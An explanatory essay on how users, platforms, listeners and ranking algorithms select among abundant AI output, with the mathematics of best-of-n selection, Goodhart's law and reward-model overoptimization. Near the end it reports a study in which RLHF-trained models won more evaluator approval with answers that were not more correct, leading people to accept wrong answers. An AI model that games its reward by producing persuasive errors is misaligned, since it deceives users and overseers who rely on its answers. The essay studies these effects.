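# What Popularity, Engagement and Editors Select from Abundant AI Output

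## Who selects AI output on its way from the model to the public?

Generative AI systems, programs that produce text, images, music, video or computer code on request, now make far more than anyone could look through. The streaming service Deezer alone receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take about six months to play. What the public hears, reads or watches therefore depends heavily on choices that users, companies, audiences and ranking programs make after generation.

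*Curation* is any choice after generation about which AI outputs to keep, publish, show, share, buy or reuse. A *selector* is whoever or whatever makes the choice, such as a user, an editor, a moderator, a buyer or a ranking algorithm. The *target* is the quality people want the choice to secure, such as accuracy or artistic merit. Selectors can rarely measure the target directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable signal such as clicks, votes or sales. Many proxies come from *engagement*, the recorded behavior of users (clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares). The *selection rule* is whatever a selector rewards in practice, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose a music service wants to offer songs that people will come to love, and demotes the songs that people skip. If listeners tend to skip songs with slow openings, the service's selection rule penalizes slow openings,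 even though nobody at the company objects to them.

A *visible flaw* is a defect that the selector can notice when choosing, and a *hidden flaw* is one that the selector cannot. The same defect can be visible to one selector and hidden from another. For example, some listeners object to music that no person performed. Wendel reports that in a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97% could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. The test was short, and three other songs might have given a different figure. Still, most of the listeners who object could not have acted on their objection by ear. Deezer's detection software can act on it for them by looking for signatures that music generators leave in the audio.

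### Six points of choice

An AI-made song can pass six points of choice on its way to an audience and, sometimes, into a later model.

| Point of choice | Selector | Proxy | Target people assume it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a version | The user | How the versions sound on a quick listen | The best version of the song the user had in mind |
| Publishing | The user, under the AI company's limits | The user's own liking | A song worth other people's time |
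| Acceptance | Distributor and streaming service | Upload patterns, duplicates, paperwork, signs of AI origin | A catalog free of fraud and junk |
| Ranking | Recommendation algorithm, playlist editors | Skips, complaints, artist labels | Music the listener will value |
| Response | Listeners | The first seconds, the title, the play count | Musical merit |
| Reuse | Whoever assembles a training dataset | An earlier user's pick, or a predicted taste score | Good examples for a model to learn from |

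A parent who wants a lullaby can describe it to Suno, a service that turns a written description into a finished song with vocals. Suno's *v6 FAQ* states that each request uses 10 credits and makes two songs. Its rival Udio also makes two per click, according to Udio's *Credits and credit limits*. Users therefore get two versions to compare without asking for a choice. A parent who likes neither can reword the request and get two more. Suno's *Start making music for free* lists a Pro plan with enough credits for up to 500 songs a month, or 250 pairs.

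New songs on Suno are private by default (Suno, *Troubleshooting*), so keeping a version does not publish it. Many songs stay private. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), describes most of the music on the service as personal, such as a lullaby, and says it may never be made public.

Since September 2026 Suno has also limited downloads. *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) caps them at 20 a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for subscribers to the more expensive Premier plan. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* reports that a paying subscriber must use a download on a song before releasing, selling or licensing it. A Pro user who generates all 500 songs the plan allows each month can download one in 25 without paying more. That user has to judge whether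 a song is among the month's best 20, which is a much harsher test than whether it is good enough.

The cap may not have that effect often, because subscribers can buy extra downloads, Premier subscribers who work in Suno's production suite face no limit, and Shulman expects the vast majority of users to notice no difference. Suno said the cap was meant to hinder people who export music in bulk. In the same post, Shulman writes that "we don't think it's our role to decide what has artistic value". He is probably sincere, but the quota still requires heavy users to make that decision.

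If the parent does release the lullaby, it normally goes through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to the streaming services. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, reports that Apple Music and Amazon Music do most of their checking at this stage, by asking for metadata tags and legal proof of consent to the use of training data. Spotify runs a spam filter that, according to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million ‘Spam’ Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*, targets mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in searches, and artificially short tracks. These are sensible signs of fraud but have little to do with music, so a dull song of ordinary length gets through if it is uploaded once with the required tags and proof of consent.

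Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms addressed AI-generated content explicitly, and most of those applied their existing content rules to it and covered its disclosure. The rest relied on their general moderation policies. Under these rules, platforms mostly checked whether an item was permissible and where it came from, and seldom whether it was good. The rules will have changed since mid-2025.

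Acceptance puts the lullaby in the catalog but doesn't guarantee it an audience. So far in 2026, Spotify has kept more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations while leaving them in its catalog, and Houghton reports that it uses skip rates and listeners' flags to do so. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reports that Spotify's aim is "more music made by authentic, human artists". Skip rates don't measure whether a song was made by such an artist, because people skip many songs that were and may let a bland synthetic one play while they cook.

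Under a second rule, Spotify labels a profile an "AI Persona" if it does not represent a real human being. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that music from such profiles appears in no algorithmic or editorial playlist, so it enters a listener's feed only if they follow the profile or search for it. Musicians who use AI as a tool and present themselves honestly can keep their verified status. The lullaby may therefore stay eligible for algorithmic recommendation if the parent releases it under a real name, but not under an invented singer's name.

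Listeners choose next, mostly without thinking that they are choosing for anyone else. A person who skips the lullaby after ten seconds wants to hear something different at that moment, but the service records the skip and counts it against the song when it next decides what to recommend.

The last point is easiest to document for images. Midjourney, an image generator, answers a prompt with four pictures, and the user can ask for one of them at higher resolution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) notes that JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, contains only pictures that users enlarged in this way. LAION-Aesthetics, another dataset, includes AI images that a program picked by predicting how people would rate them. A picture that someone enlarged for a desktop background can therefore become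 an example of good work for a later model to learn from, which starts a retraining loop.

### Optimization without a designer

To optimize is to search a set of alternatives for the ones that score higher on some measure, and the searcher need not know what the measure is. Ferbach and colleagues describe a user's pick with a standard model of choice. Each version *x* has an appeal *r(x)*, and a user who sees *K* versions keeps version *k* with probability

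$$P(\text{keep } x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}$$

The function *r* only summarizes users' preferences. Suppose half of all the songs a generator makes have a catchy hook, and a hook adds 1 to a song's appeal. A user who gets one song with a hook and one without keeps the catchy one 73% of the time. Over all pairs, including those where both songs have a hook or neither does, users' choices raise the share of catchy songs from 50% to about 62%. With four versions instead of two, the share would reach about 68%. In both cases, the share rises without anyone asking for more hooks or changing the generator.

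Ferbach and colleagues prove that as the number of versions grows, the distribution of versions that users keep approaches the generator's original distribution multiplied by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescaled. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a similar formula. In RLHF, a developer collects people's ratings of a model's outputs, often from paid workers, fits a reward function *r* to the ratings, and trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result is the starting distribution multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and again rescaled, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The two formulas are the same when β is 1 and *r* is the same in both.

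Selection by users happens under different circumstances from RLHF. RLHF normally happens before release and has a declared objective. The developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions, holds the reward function and can test the trained model for side effects. None of this applies when users pick outputs. As Ferbach and colleagues note, a model that learns from curated data has no access to the reward function or to the versions that users rejected. Their choice model also simplifies by giving all users the same *r*. Real users disagree, and where their tastes conflict, they tend to cancel out in the pooled result, leaving the preference that most of them share.

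The six points of choice then multiply. If $s_1(x)$ is the chance that an item like *x* passes the first point, $s_2(x)$ its chance of passing the second once it has passed the first, and so on, the items that reach the public follow the distribution

$$p_{\text{public}}(x)\propto p(x)\,s_1(x)\,s_2(x)\,s_3(x)\cdots$$

where *p(x)* is what the generator made. The logarithms of the pass rates add up, and their sum does the work of a reward function. Let catchy songs be one and a half times as likely as others to pass each of four points. That is a mild preference, and at any single point an observer might not bother to remark on it. After four points the odds in favor of catchy songs have risen fivefold. For a flaw that is hidden from every selector the ratio is 1 each time, so a fifth or sixth check of the same sort removes none of it (unless the flaw happens to go along with something that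 selectors do notice). The pass rates are not fixed numbers in practice, because a song's chances depend on what else is competing that week, but the multiplication holds all the same.

No one in the chain chose this combined objective, so each participant can truthfully say that deciding what the public hears was never their job. The parent chose between two lullabies, Suno limited bulk exports, the distributor checked paperwork, Spotify acted against spam, and a listener wanted something faster. The chain would also be awkward to audit, because an outsider would need both Suno's record of rejected versions and Spotify's skip counts to work out what it rewards as a whole.

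### Two expectations

Some people who think about this chain expect that, although AI output is easy to generate and mostly poor, users, editors and audiences will discard the poor part and leave what is decent. Houghton quotes a similar forecast from Spotify, that as AI makes music more abundant, "listeners will value human artistry even more". Others expect people to spread whatever appeals to them, so that flattering, shocking or merely smooth output does better than it deserves, and any flaw that adds to the appeal spreads with it. Both sides can agree that selection is powerful, but they disagree about how well the proxies track the targets, which may differ from one kind of flaw to another.

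Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, work out conditions under which something like the hopeful expectation would come true. In their model, *m* providers each make one item per period. A good item costs effort and a poor one costs nothing, yet both earn the same payment per view. Consumers have time for only a fraction σ of the items. They can sample at random, or they can pay a search cost $c_A$ to pick out the good ones. If a good item is worth $b_H$ to them and a poor one $b_L$, the most that searching can ever gain them over random sampling is

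$$m\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H-b_L)$$

When the maximum gain from searching is less than the search cost $c_A$, searching is never worthwhile. Consumers stop searching, effort no longer attracts extra views, and good items disappear, however many there were at the start. With 20 items, time for half of them and a quality gap of 1, the maximum gain is 5, so a search cost of 10 leads to collapse. With a quality gap of 3 and a search cost of 2, good and poor items can coexist. In the paper's example of this case, its formulas put about 93% of providers at high effort in the long run, with fewer than 4% of consumers searching at any time, so a small discerning minority can apparently sustain quality for everyone else. Even then, the market can collapse if it starts with almost no good items and almost nobody looking for them.

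The result is theoretical, and two of its assumptions favor an optimistic conclusion. The first is that each provider makes one item per period, but a person with a music generator can upload thousands. The second is that poor items get only the views that random sampling gives them, but the concern is that some poor items are appealing enough to get more.

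## How strongly can selection change a body of AI output, and in which direction?

How far an appealing flaw spreads depends mainly on how choosy the selector is and how closely the flaw correlates with the proxy. The same is true in animal breeding. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk may also unintentionally change the herd's size, temper and fertility.

*Selection strength* is how far the chosen items score above average on the proxy, measured in standard deviations. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of items lie within one standard deviation of the average, and keeping the best of *n* items gives an average strength of 0.56 for 2 items, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The strength grows slowly because a new candidate raises it only by beating all the earlier ones, and even a million candidates yield only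 4.86. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ as an upper bound. A Suno user who keeps the better of two versions applies a strength of 0.56, and a Pro subscriber who makes 500 songs a month and downloads the best 20 applies about 2.15.

Selectivity can also be measured in bits, or yes-or-no questions. Picking one item among *n* takes $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 1 bit for a pair, 6.6 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a matching quantity from statistics. Keeping only the fraction *w* of items that pass a test moves the distribution of items by $\log(1/w)$, which is again 6.6 bits for the top 1%. Stronger selection doesn't guarantee better output, since keeping the one song in a hundred whose title comes first in the alphabet also takes 6.6 bits.

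### Correlated traits

Selectors choose on the proxy, but each item arrives whole, with its accuracy, length and tone attached. A *correlated trait* is a property that nobody selects for but that shifts because it goes along with the proxy. If the trait and the proxy are both roughly normal and have correlation ρ, an item one standard deviation above average on the proxy stands, on average, ρ standard deviations above average on the trait. Selection of strength *i* therefore shifts the trait by

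$$\Delta=\rho\, i$$

This is a relative of the breeder's equation in genetics, $R=h^2S$, where *S* is the lead of the chosen parents over the herd and $h^2$ is the part of that lead that their offspring inherit. The most general form is the Price equation. When parents and offspring don't differ, or there are no offspring, it reduces to

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,z)}{\bar s}$$

where *z* is the trait, *s* is each item's chance of passing, and $\bar s$ is the average chance. It requires no bell curve. For the pairs of songs with and without a catchy hook, it gives the same rise, from 50% to about 62%, as the choice formula did.

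Take an invented example. Among the posts that an AI system writes on some subject, let engagement correlate 0.3 with usefulness, −0.2 with accuracy and 0.5 with sensationalism. A feed that shows only the most engaging post then produces these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Candidates | Bits | Selection strength | Usefulness | Accuracy | Sensationalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | +0.17 | −0.11 | +0.28 |
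| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | +0.46 | −0.31 | +0.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | +0.75 | −0.50 | +1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | +0.97 | −0.65 | +1.62 |

With 100 candidates, the typical winner is more sensational than 89% of the pool, more useful than about 77%, and less accurate than 69%. The same feed could therefore support both the view that selection improves AI output and the view that it makes it worse. Adding candidates makes each shift larger but doesn't change its direction, which depends on the sign of the correlation. About three winners in ten would still be more accurate than the average post, so a reader who checks only a handful could easily miss the drop in accuracy.

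### Keeping the top and removing the bottom

Much moderation removes the worst items rather than selecting the best. Removing the worst 5% raises the average of the measured trait by only about 0.11 standard deviations and amounts to 0.07 bits of selection. If the feed in the example removed the 5% least engaging posts, usefulness would rise by 0.03 and accuracy would fall by 0.02, changes nobody would notice.

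Removing the worst items is still the right way to deal with a visible flaw that is confined to them. If 5% of uploads are fraudulent and a filter recognizes every one, removing them eliminates fraud, even if average quality barely changes. But a filter is much less effective against flaws it detects only indirectly. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with usefulness, removing the lowest-scoring 5% of posts reduces the share that were originally among the 5% least useful from 5% to about 4.5%.

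Removing the lowest-scoring items also has little effect on a later selection from the top. If a platform removes the bottom 5% and then picks the best of 100 remaining items by the same proxy, the result is about the same as picking the best of 105 from the full pool, because the removed items had almost no chance of winning. A platform can therefore delete millions of items while its ranking still determines almost entirely what kind of content people see.

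### What limits the shift

Selection strength is measured in standard deviations, so selection of a given strength changes a varied pool a lot and a uniform pool hardly at all. If a music generator returns two nearly identical songs, the user's choice between them has almost no effect, and if it never writes in 7/8 time, picking can't produce a song in 7/8. Ferbach and colleagues prove a version of both limits for their choice model. Picking one of *K* versions can make any kind of version at most *K* times as common as it was, and the gain in appeal they can guarantee is proportional to how much appeal varies among the versions.

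Noise also limits selection. Suppose luck contributes as much variance to a score as merit does. The top scorer of ten then appears to be 2.18 standard deviations of merit above the mean, but only half of that lead is real. The selector therefore gains 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 from a noiseless score. This overestimate of the winner's merit is called the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested selection on small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a short test. The researchers also scored every rewrite on 600 other questions. When the test had 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the setting. In a preregistered follow-up,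 the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on their 16 selection questions than on held-out ones. With 256 selection questions, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. Most proposals after the first round were harmful, so a selector that cannot tell candidates apart will sometimes keep a change for the worse and record it as progress.

When several selectors act in sequence, their bits add, but their strengths add only if they judge different things. Picking one in ten twice on the same proxy is equivalent to picking one in a hundred once, which has a strength of 2.51 rather than 3.08. If the proxies are uncorrelated, each selector applies its full strength in its own direction, and the shifts in any third trait add up. For example, if an editor picks the best of four drafts using a judgment that correlates 0.5 with accuracy, accuracy rises by about 0.51. If the feed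 from the invented example then picks one in a hundred of the editor's choices, accuracy falls by 0.50. The editor's two bits of selection and the feed's 6.6 bits nearly cancel in their effect on accuracy, but the sensationalism added by the feed remains.

### How a proxy fails under strong selection

All this assumes that the correlation found among ordinary items also holds among extreme ones. Goodhart's law is the common name for what happens when it doesn't. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished:

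- **Regressional.** The proxy is the target plus noise, so winners are partly lucky. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players, and on average better ones, but not the best.
- **Extremal.** Strong selection reaches items so unusual that the relation between proxy and target no longer holds for them. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the target go together without one causing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't inform anyone.
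- **Adversarial.** Somebody games the proxy, for instance by buying fake plays.

Causal and adversarial failures matter most once producers respond to the selection rule. In a fixed pool of finished items, the regressional effect alone would only make the gains smaller than they look. Stronger selection would make the selected items worse only if there were also an extremal effect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed such a reversal. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, stand in for the people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, used each small model to pick the best of *n* answers, and looked up what the large model thought of the winners. As *n* grew, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell.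 The curve followed

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where α and β depend on the small model's size and on how much data trained it. The researchers chose the formula after seeing picks from up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. By this formula the gain disappears at twice the *d* of the peak, which in numbers of candidates is very far away. If the best *n* were 100, selection would remain better than a random draw until *n* reached about five million. A company that watches its results has plenty of time to notice the decline, provided that it measures the target and not just the proxy, which keeps going up.

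*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effects of selecting by a proxy score in a small example with a handful of possible outputs. One proxy overrates outputs that are both rare and poor. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, because small samples seldom contain the overrated outputs, and then falls toward 0.10, because large samples nearly always contain them. Another proxy overrates a common output, and selecting by it lowers the true reward from the start. The second problem is easier to catch because a small test would reveal it.

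### Why the tail of the error matters

If a proxy is the target plus an error, whether strong selection eventually fails depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the target and light-tailed (as a normal distribution is), selecting for an ever higher proxy raises the target without limit, as long as the target has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extremely large values occasionally occur, and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, selection eventually does no better than a random draw, because the highest scores almost always come from one very large error. For example, if a chance mention by a celebrity can multiply a video's views a thousandfold, the most viewed video of the year may be there because of such a mention. The reward models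 that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors were too.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases in between. For a target with an upper limit, normal errors let the winners approach the best possible value, while errors with exponential tails lead to a plateau. Ferbach and colleagues' choice model also reaches a plateau, with the share of catchy songs stopping at 73% even if users could compare unlimited versions. Heavy-tailed errors bring the winners back to the average. Most troubling for AI output, even normal errors can push the winners *below* the average if bad items have more variable scores than good ones.

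Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple formula for that case. Let right answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger spread $\sigma_w$. Picking the best of a few favors right answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

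$$n^\star\approx e^{g^2/2},\qquad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Suppose true stories score one point higher on average than false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes near 3,000 candidates if the standard deviation for false stories is 1.25, and near 7 if it is 1.5. A wider spread for false stories is plausible because a writer who need not stick to the facts has more ways to be dull and more ways to be gripping. A platform that compared typical true and false stories would find that the true ones scored higher and might conclude that its proxy was safe, even though the few stories that most people saw were false.

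### What later work changed

The pattern in Gao and colleagues' curve is, in theory, a general risk for learned proxies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when the reward model is imperfect, picking the best of *n* candidates can give worse results beyond a critical *n*. They also give a more cautious selection rule that stops favoring higher scores past a certain point, so its results do not degrade as the number of candidates grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the score distribution's tail to decide between bold and cautious selection.

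The failure was less common in tests of real reward models than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In only six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, did the top-scoring eighth of answers do worse than the average answer. Some of those failures were serious. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program less often than choosing at random, by 17 percentage points. The pools contained only 32 answers per question, though, and a feed that shows one post in 10,000 selects far more strongly than that. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite pool can't rule out a decline in quality when selecting from a larger one.

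More data about preferences allows harder selection. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best achievable gain for each. The gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory implies. By their rule, the number of candidates can rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons before the proxy's errors dominate. The returns are small, since 500 times as much data raises the square root of the logarithm by about 40%. A large platform records far more than 300,000 comparisons, which should reduce the noise. If what users click on differs from what they would value, more data does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what they click on.

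### When a flawed proxy is still worth using

Selecting on a proxy can raise the target even when the two are almost uncorrelated among the highest scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. It occurs when both traits are normally distributed and the proxy tracks the target well enough. As selection gets stricter, the correlation among the selected items approaches zero while the target keeps rising. In the invented example, engagement correlates 0.3 with usefulness across all posts but only about 0.1 within the top 1%. A researcher who studied only those top posts might conclude that engagement is almost unrelated to usefulness, although the posts are on average 0.8 standard deviations more useful than the full set.

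A weak proxy for usefulness can also match a more accurate editor if it selects from many more posts. If clicks correlate with usefulness at 0.3, the most-clicked of 1,000 posts will on average be 0.97 standard deviations more useful than the mean. An editor with time to read only ten posts would need a correlation of 0.63 to do as well. When posts cost almost nothing to generate but take ten minutes each to read, selecting by clicks may be the better method if usefulness is the only goal.

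Moderate selection usually isn't the best policy. As long as traits are normally distributed, their average shifts all grow in proportion to selection strength, so each unit of strength in the example raises usefulness by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers accuracy by 0.2. Leaving sensationalism aside, a reader who values a standard deviation of accuracy less than 1.5 times as much as one of usefulness gains from every increase in strength. A reader who values accuracy more than that loses even when the feed chooses between just two posts. Moderate selection is best only if something stops the gains and losses from growing in proportion, such as a heavy-tailed trait, noisier scores for bad items, or a harm that grows faster than the average shift.

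Harms of that last sort are common, because people often care less about average accuracy than about large errors. If a post counts as dangerous when its accuracy is more than two standard deviations below the pool's average, about 2.3% of all posts are dangerous, compared with about 6.4% of the winners of a best-of-100 pick. For jokes about cats, the extra usefulness is probably worth the added risk. A service that answers questions about drug doses should not select on engagement unless someone checks the doses afterwards.

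## What changes when a person picks the best of several AI outputs?

To isolate the effect of picking, researchers can generate a batch of outputs, have someone choose from it, draw others from the same batch at random, and show both kinds to people who don't know which is which. Two studies come close to this design, but both are about poetry and used models that are now long out of date.

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it produced a batch of poems for each opening. In one condition the two researchers agreed on the best poem in the batch, and in the other they drew one at random. A group of 384 readers saw ten pairs, each with a human poem and a GPT-2 poem, and chose the one they liked more. Another 185 readers tried to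 tell which poem was which, with a small cash reward for being right.

| Average out of 10 pairs (guessing gives 5) | Random GPT-2 poem | Picked GPT-2 poem |
|---|---|---|
| Readers preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |
| Readers identified the human poem | 6.55 | 5.37 |

Picking the best GPT-2 poems reduced readers' preference for human poems by about a quarter. It reduced their above-chance accuracy at telling who wrote each poem by about three quarters, leaving them no longer reliably better than chance. The researchers were looking for the best poems, but their choices did more to make GPT-2's work pass for human than to make readers like it. Knowing that readers would be tested on authorship may have influenced those choices. The worst GPT-2 poems may also have been recognizable by their obvious nonsense, which is the easiest thing for a picker to reject.

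In the second study, Kyoto University's *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022), 385 people rated human-written haiku from a seasonal almanac and haiku by AI Issa-kun, a program from Hokkaido University. Half of the AI haiku were chosen at random, and the other half were ones that three separate raters had scored highly. Participants found the highly scored AI haiku the most beautiful and rated the random AI haiku about the same as the human ones.

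In Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022), an English account of the same study, the researchers interpret this as a success for collaboration between people and AI. The people contributed only by scoring finished haiku. The comparison is also uneven, because the three raters did not pick their favorites from the almanac. If they had, the human haiku would probably have done better too. Kyoto University notes that the raters and most of the judges were haiku amateurs. A picker's choices should please an audience most when the two have similar tastes, and a professional haiku poet might have picked differently.

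Later models can pass for human without anyone picking their best outputs, at least in short poems read by ordinary readers. Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of famous poets and, as *GPT Poetry* notes, used the first five for each poet regardless of quality. In one part of the experiment, readers identified authorship correctly 47.3% of the time. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, had GPT-4.5 continue Czech poems and used its stanzas unchanged. Their readers were right 45.8% of the time. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested randomly sampled poems from a model that had been through a poetry workshop, and readers were right 51% of the time. None of these experiments compared picked poems with random ones from the same model, so they don't show how much picking could improve the poems.

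### What the picker rewards

Porter and Machery's readers, when they weren't told who wrote the poems, rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality on average and the human poems 4.18. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers' best guess is that readers found the AI poems easier to understand. A stanza from Marklová and colleagues' study shows what an easier poem can look like. The original poem, in free verse, has two old acquaintances meeting among glowing jellyfish in a museum. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, with the stock romantic idea that time stops when two people's eyes meet. If readers prefer poems that are easy to understand, someone who compares four poems in a minute will tend to keep the one with familiar rhymes and a plain meaning, and to reject poems that need a second reading, even when that reading would have been worthwhile.

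People also like work that seems human to them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalyzed the answers of the 230 readers in Porter and Machery's experiment who rated each poem and then guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it. For every extra point readers gave a poem, the chance that they would call it human rose by 11.5 percentage points. The increase was the same for AI and human poems, so it did not come from readers recognizing real poets.

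Chen and colleagues also found a similar pattern in a much larger test of pictures, which the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. Readers judged whether a person or an AI system had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made, and then named a favorite. Among the 9,152 who did both, 76.6% thought a person had made their favorite, while 54.6% of the other respondents thought so about the same pictures. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each respondent answered "human" and how human each picture looked in general, and it was positive for all 50 pictures.

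Disliking AI art did little to stop respondents from choosing it. Of those with the lowest opinion of it, 47% picked an AI-made work as their favorite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it.

People may enjoy a work more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoyed it. There is some evidence for the first explanation. When Porter and Machery told other readers that named poets had written the poems, ratings were 0.81 points higher than when they credited an AI program. That is close to the 0.89-point gap between the poems that uninformed readers thought were human-written and those they thought were AI-written. Köbis and Mossink, however, found no clear difference in preference between readers who knew which poem was GPT-2's and those who did not. Chen and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate the explanations,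 which may well operate together.

A person choosing between two songs from Suno knows that a machine made both, so belief in a human author can't decide the choice, but a sense of intention or feeling in one of them still might. Other people may not share that impression. In the picture test, when someone's favorite was AI-made, people who hadn't chosen it judged it human 46% of the time, compared with 42% for AI-made pictures generally. That 4-point gap is much smaller than the 22-point gap for people's own favorites. One likely reason is that the pictures had few obvious signs of AI left to select against. They came from people who make AI art, and the organizer had already removed pictures with garbled text or malformed hands. GPT-2's raw output was far more uneven, so Köbis and Mossink had more to select against.

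How human a text seems can also differ from how much people like it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models to write answers aimed at each level. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step justification. Among the real answers, those with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable expression, and very slightly *less* explicit reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also built a formula that predicted the target level of the AI answers from these qualities. When they applied it to the real answers, its predictions had a correlation of between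 −0.04 and −0.10 with engagement, meaning that answers it scored higher tended to get slightly less engagement.

The researchers next had a program find the over-explained passages in AI answers, blank them out and rewrite them with less explanation. Human judges preferred the revised answers to matching real ones in 67.4% of pairs, even though they more often took the real ones for human. They were evidently rewarding something other than how human an answer seemed. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about having a model pick the best draft. If a model chooses by the same standard it writes to, it will favor thorough explanation over the qualities that went with votes. Whether that is a loss depends on which of these the user wants.

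### Whether pickers catch errors

A person who picks the best of several AI outputs can remove the visible flaws that others rely on to recognize AI work. In the picture test, 3,703 respondents said they mainly looked for small mistakes, such as badly drawn hands. They were right 61.9% of the time, barely above the overall average of about 61%. They might have done better on unscreened pictures, where such mistakes are more common.

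Factual and logical errors are harder to see. The best-known experiment on them, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), used an earlier generation of models and compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after RLHF training. People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. On questions that required an answer in words, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming problems, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In particular, evaluators confidently accepted more wrong answers as right.

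An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. To see what it could do to a picker, let a share *q* of a model's answers be right, and let an evaluator approve right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. Among the approved answers, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

so approval helps only if *a* is larger than *b*. If half of the answers are right, an error rate of 42.9% means that *a* exceeds *b* by about 14 percentage points. An error rate of 58.5% means that *b* exceeds *a* by 17. An evaluator with the second error rate who kept only approved answers would end up with more wrong ones than someone who kept answers at random. The real balance of right and wrong answers in the experiment need not have been even, but the calculation shows how little it takes for careful-looking selection to backfire.

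Training contributes more to persuasive mistakes than picking does. A person choosing among four answers can only favor a persuasive mistake that is already there, whereas training can make a model produce more of them. The experiment supports this explanation, since models trained on an ideal reward misled evaluators far less often. But the models people pick from today have usually had some training of this kind, so the options may already include persuasive mistakes.

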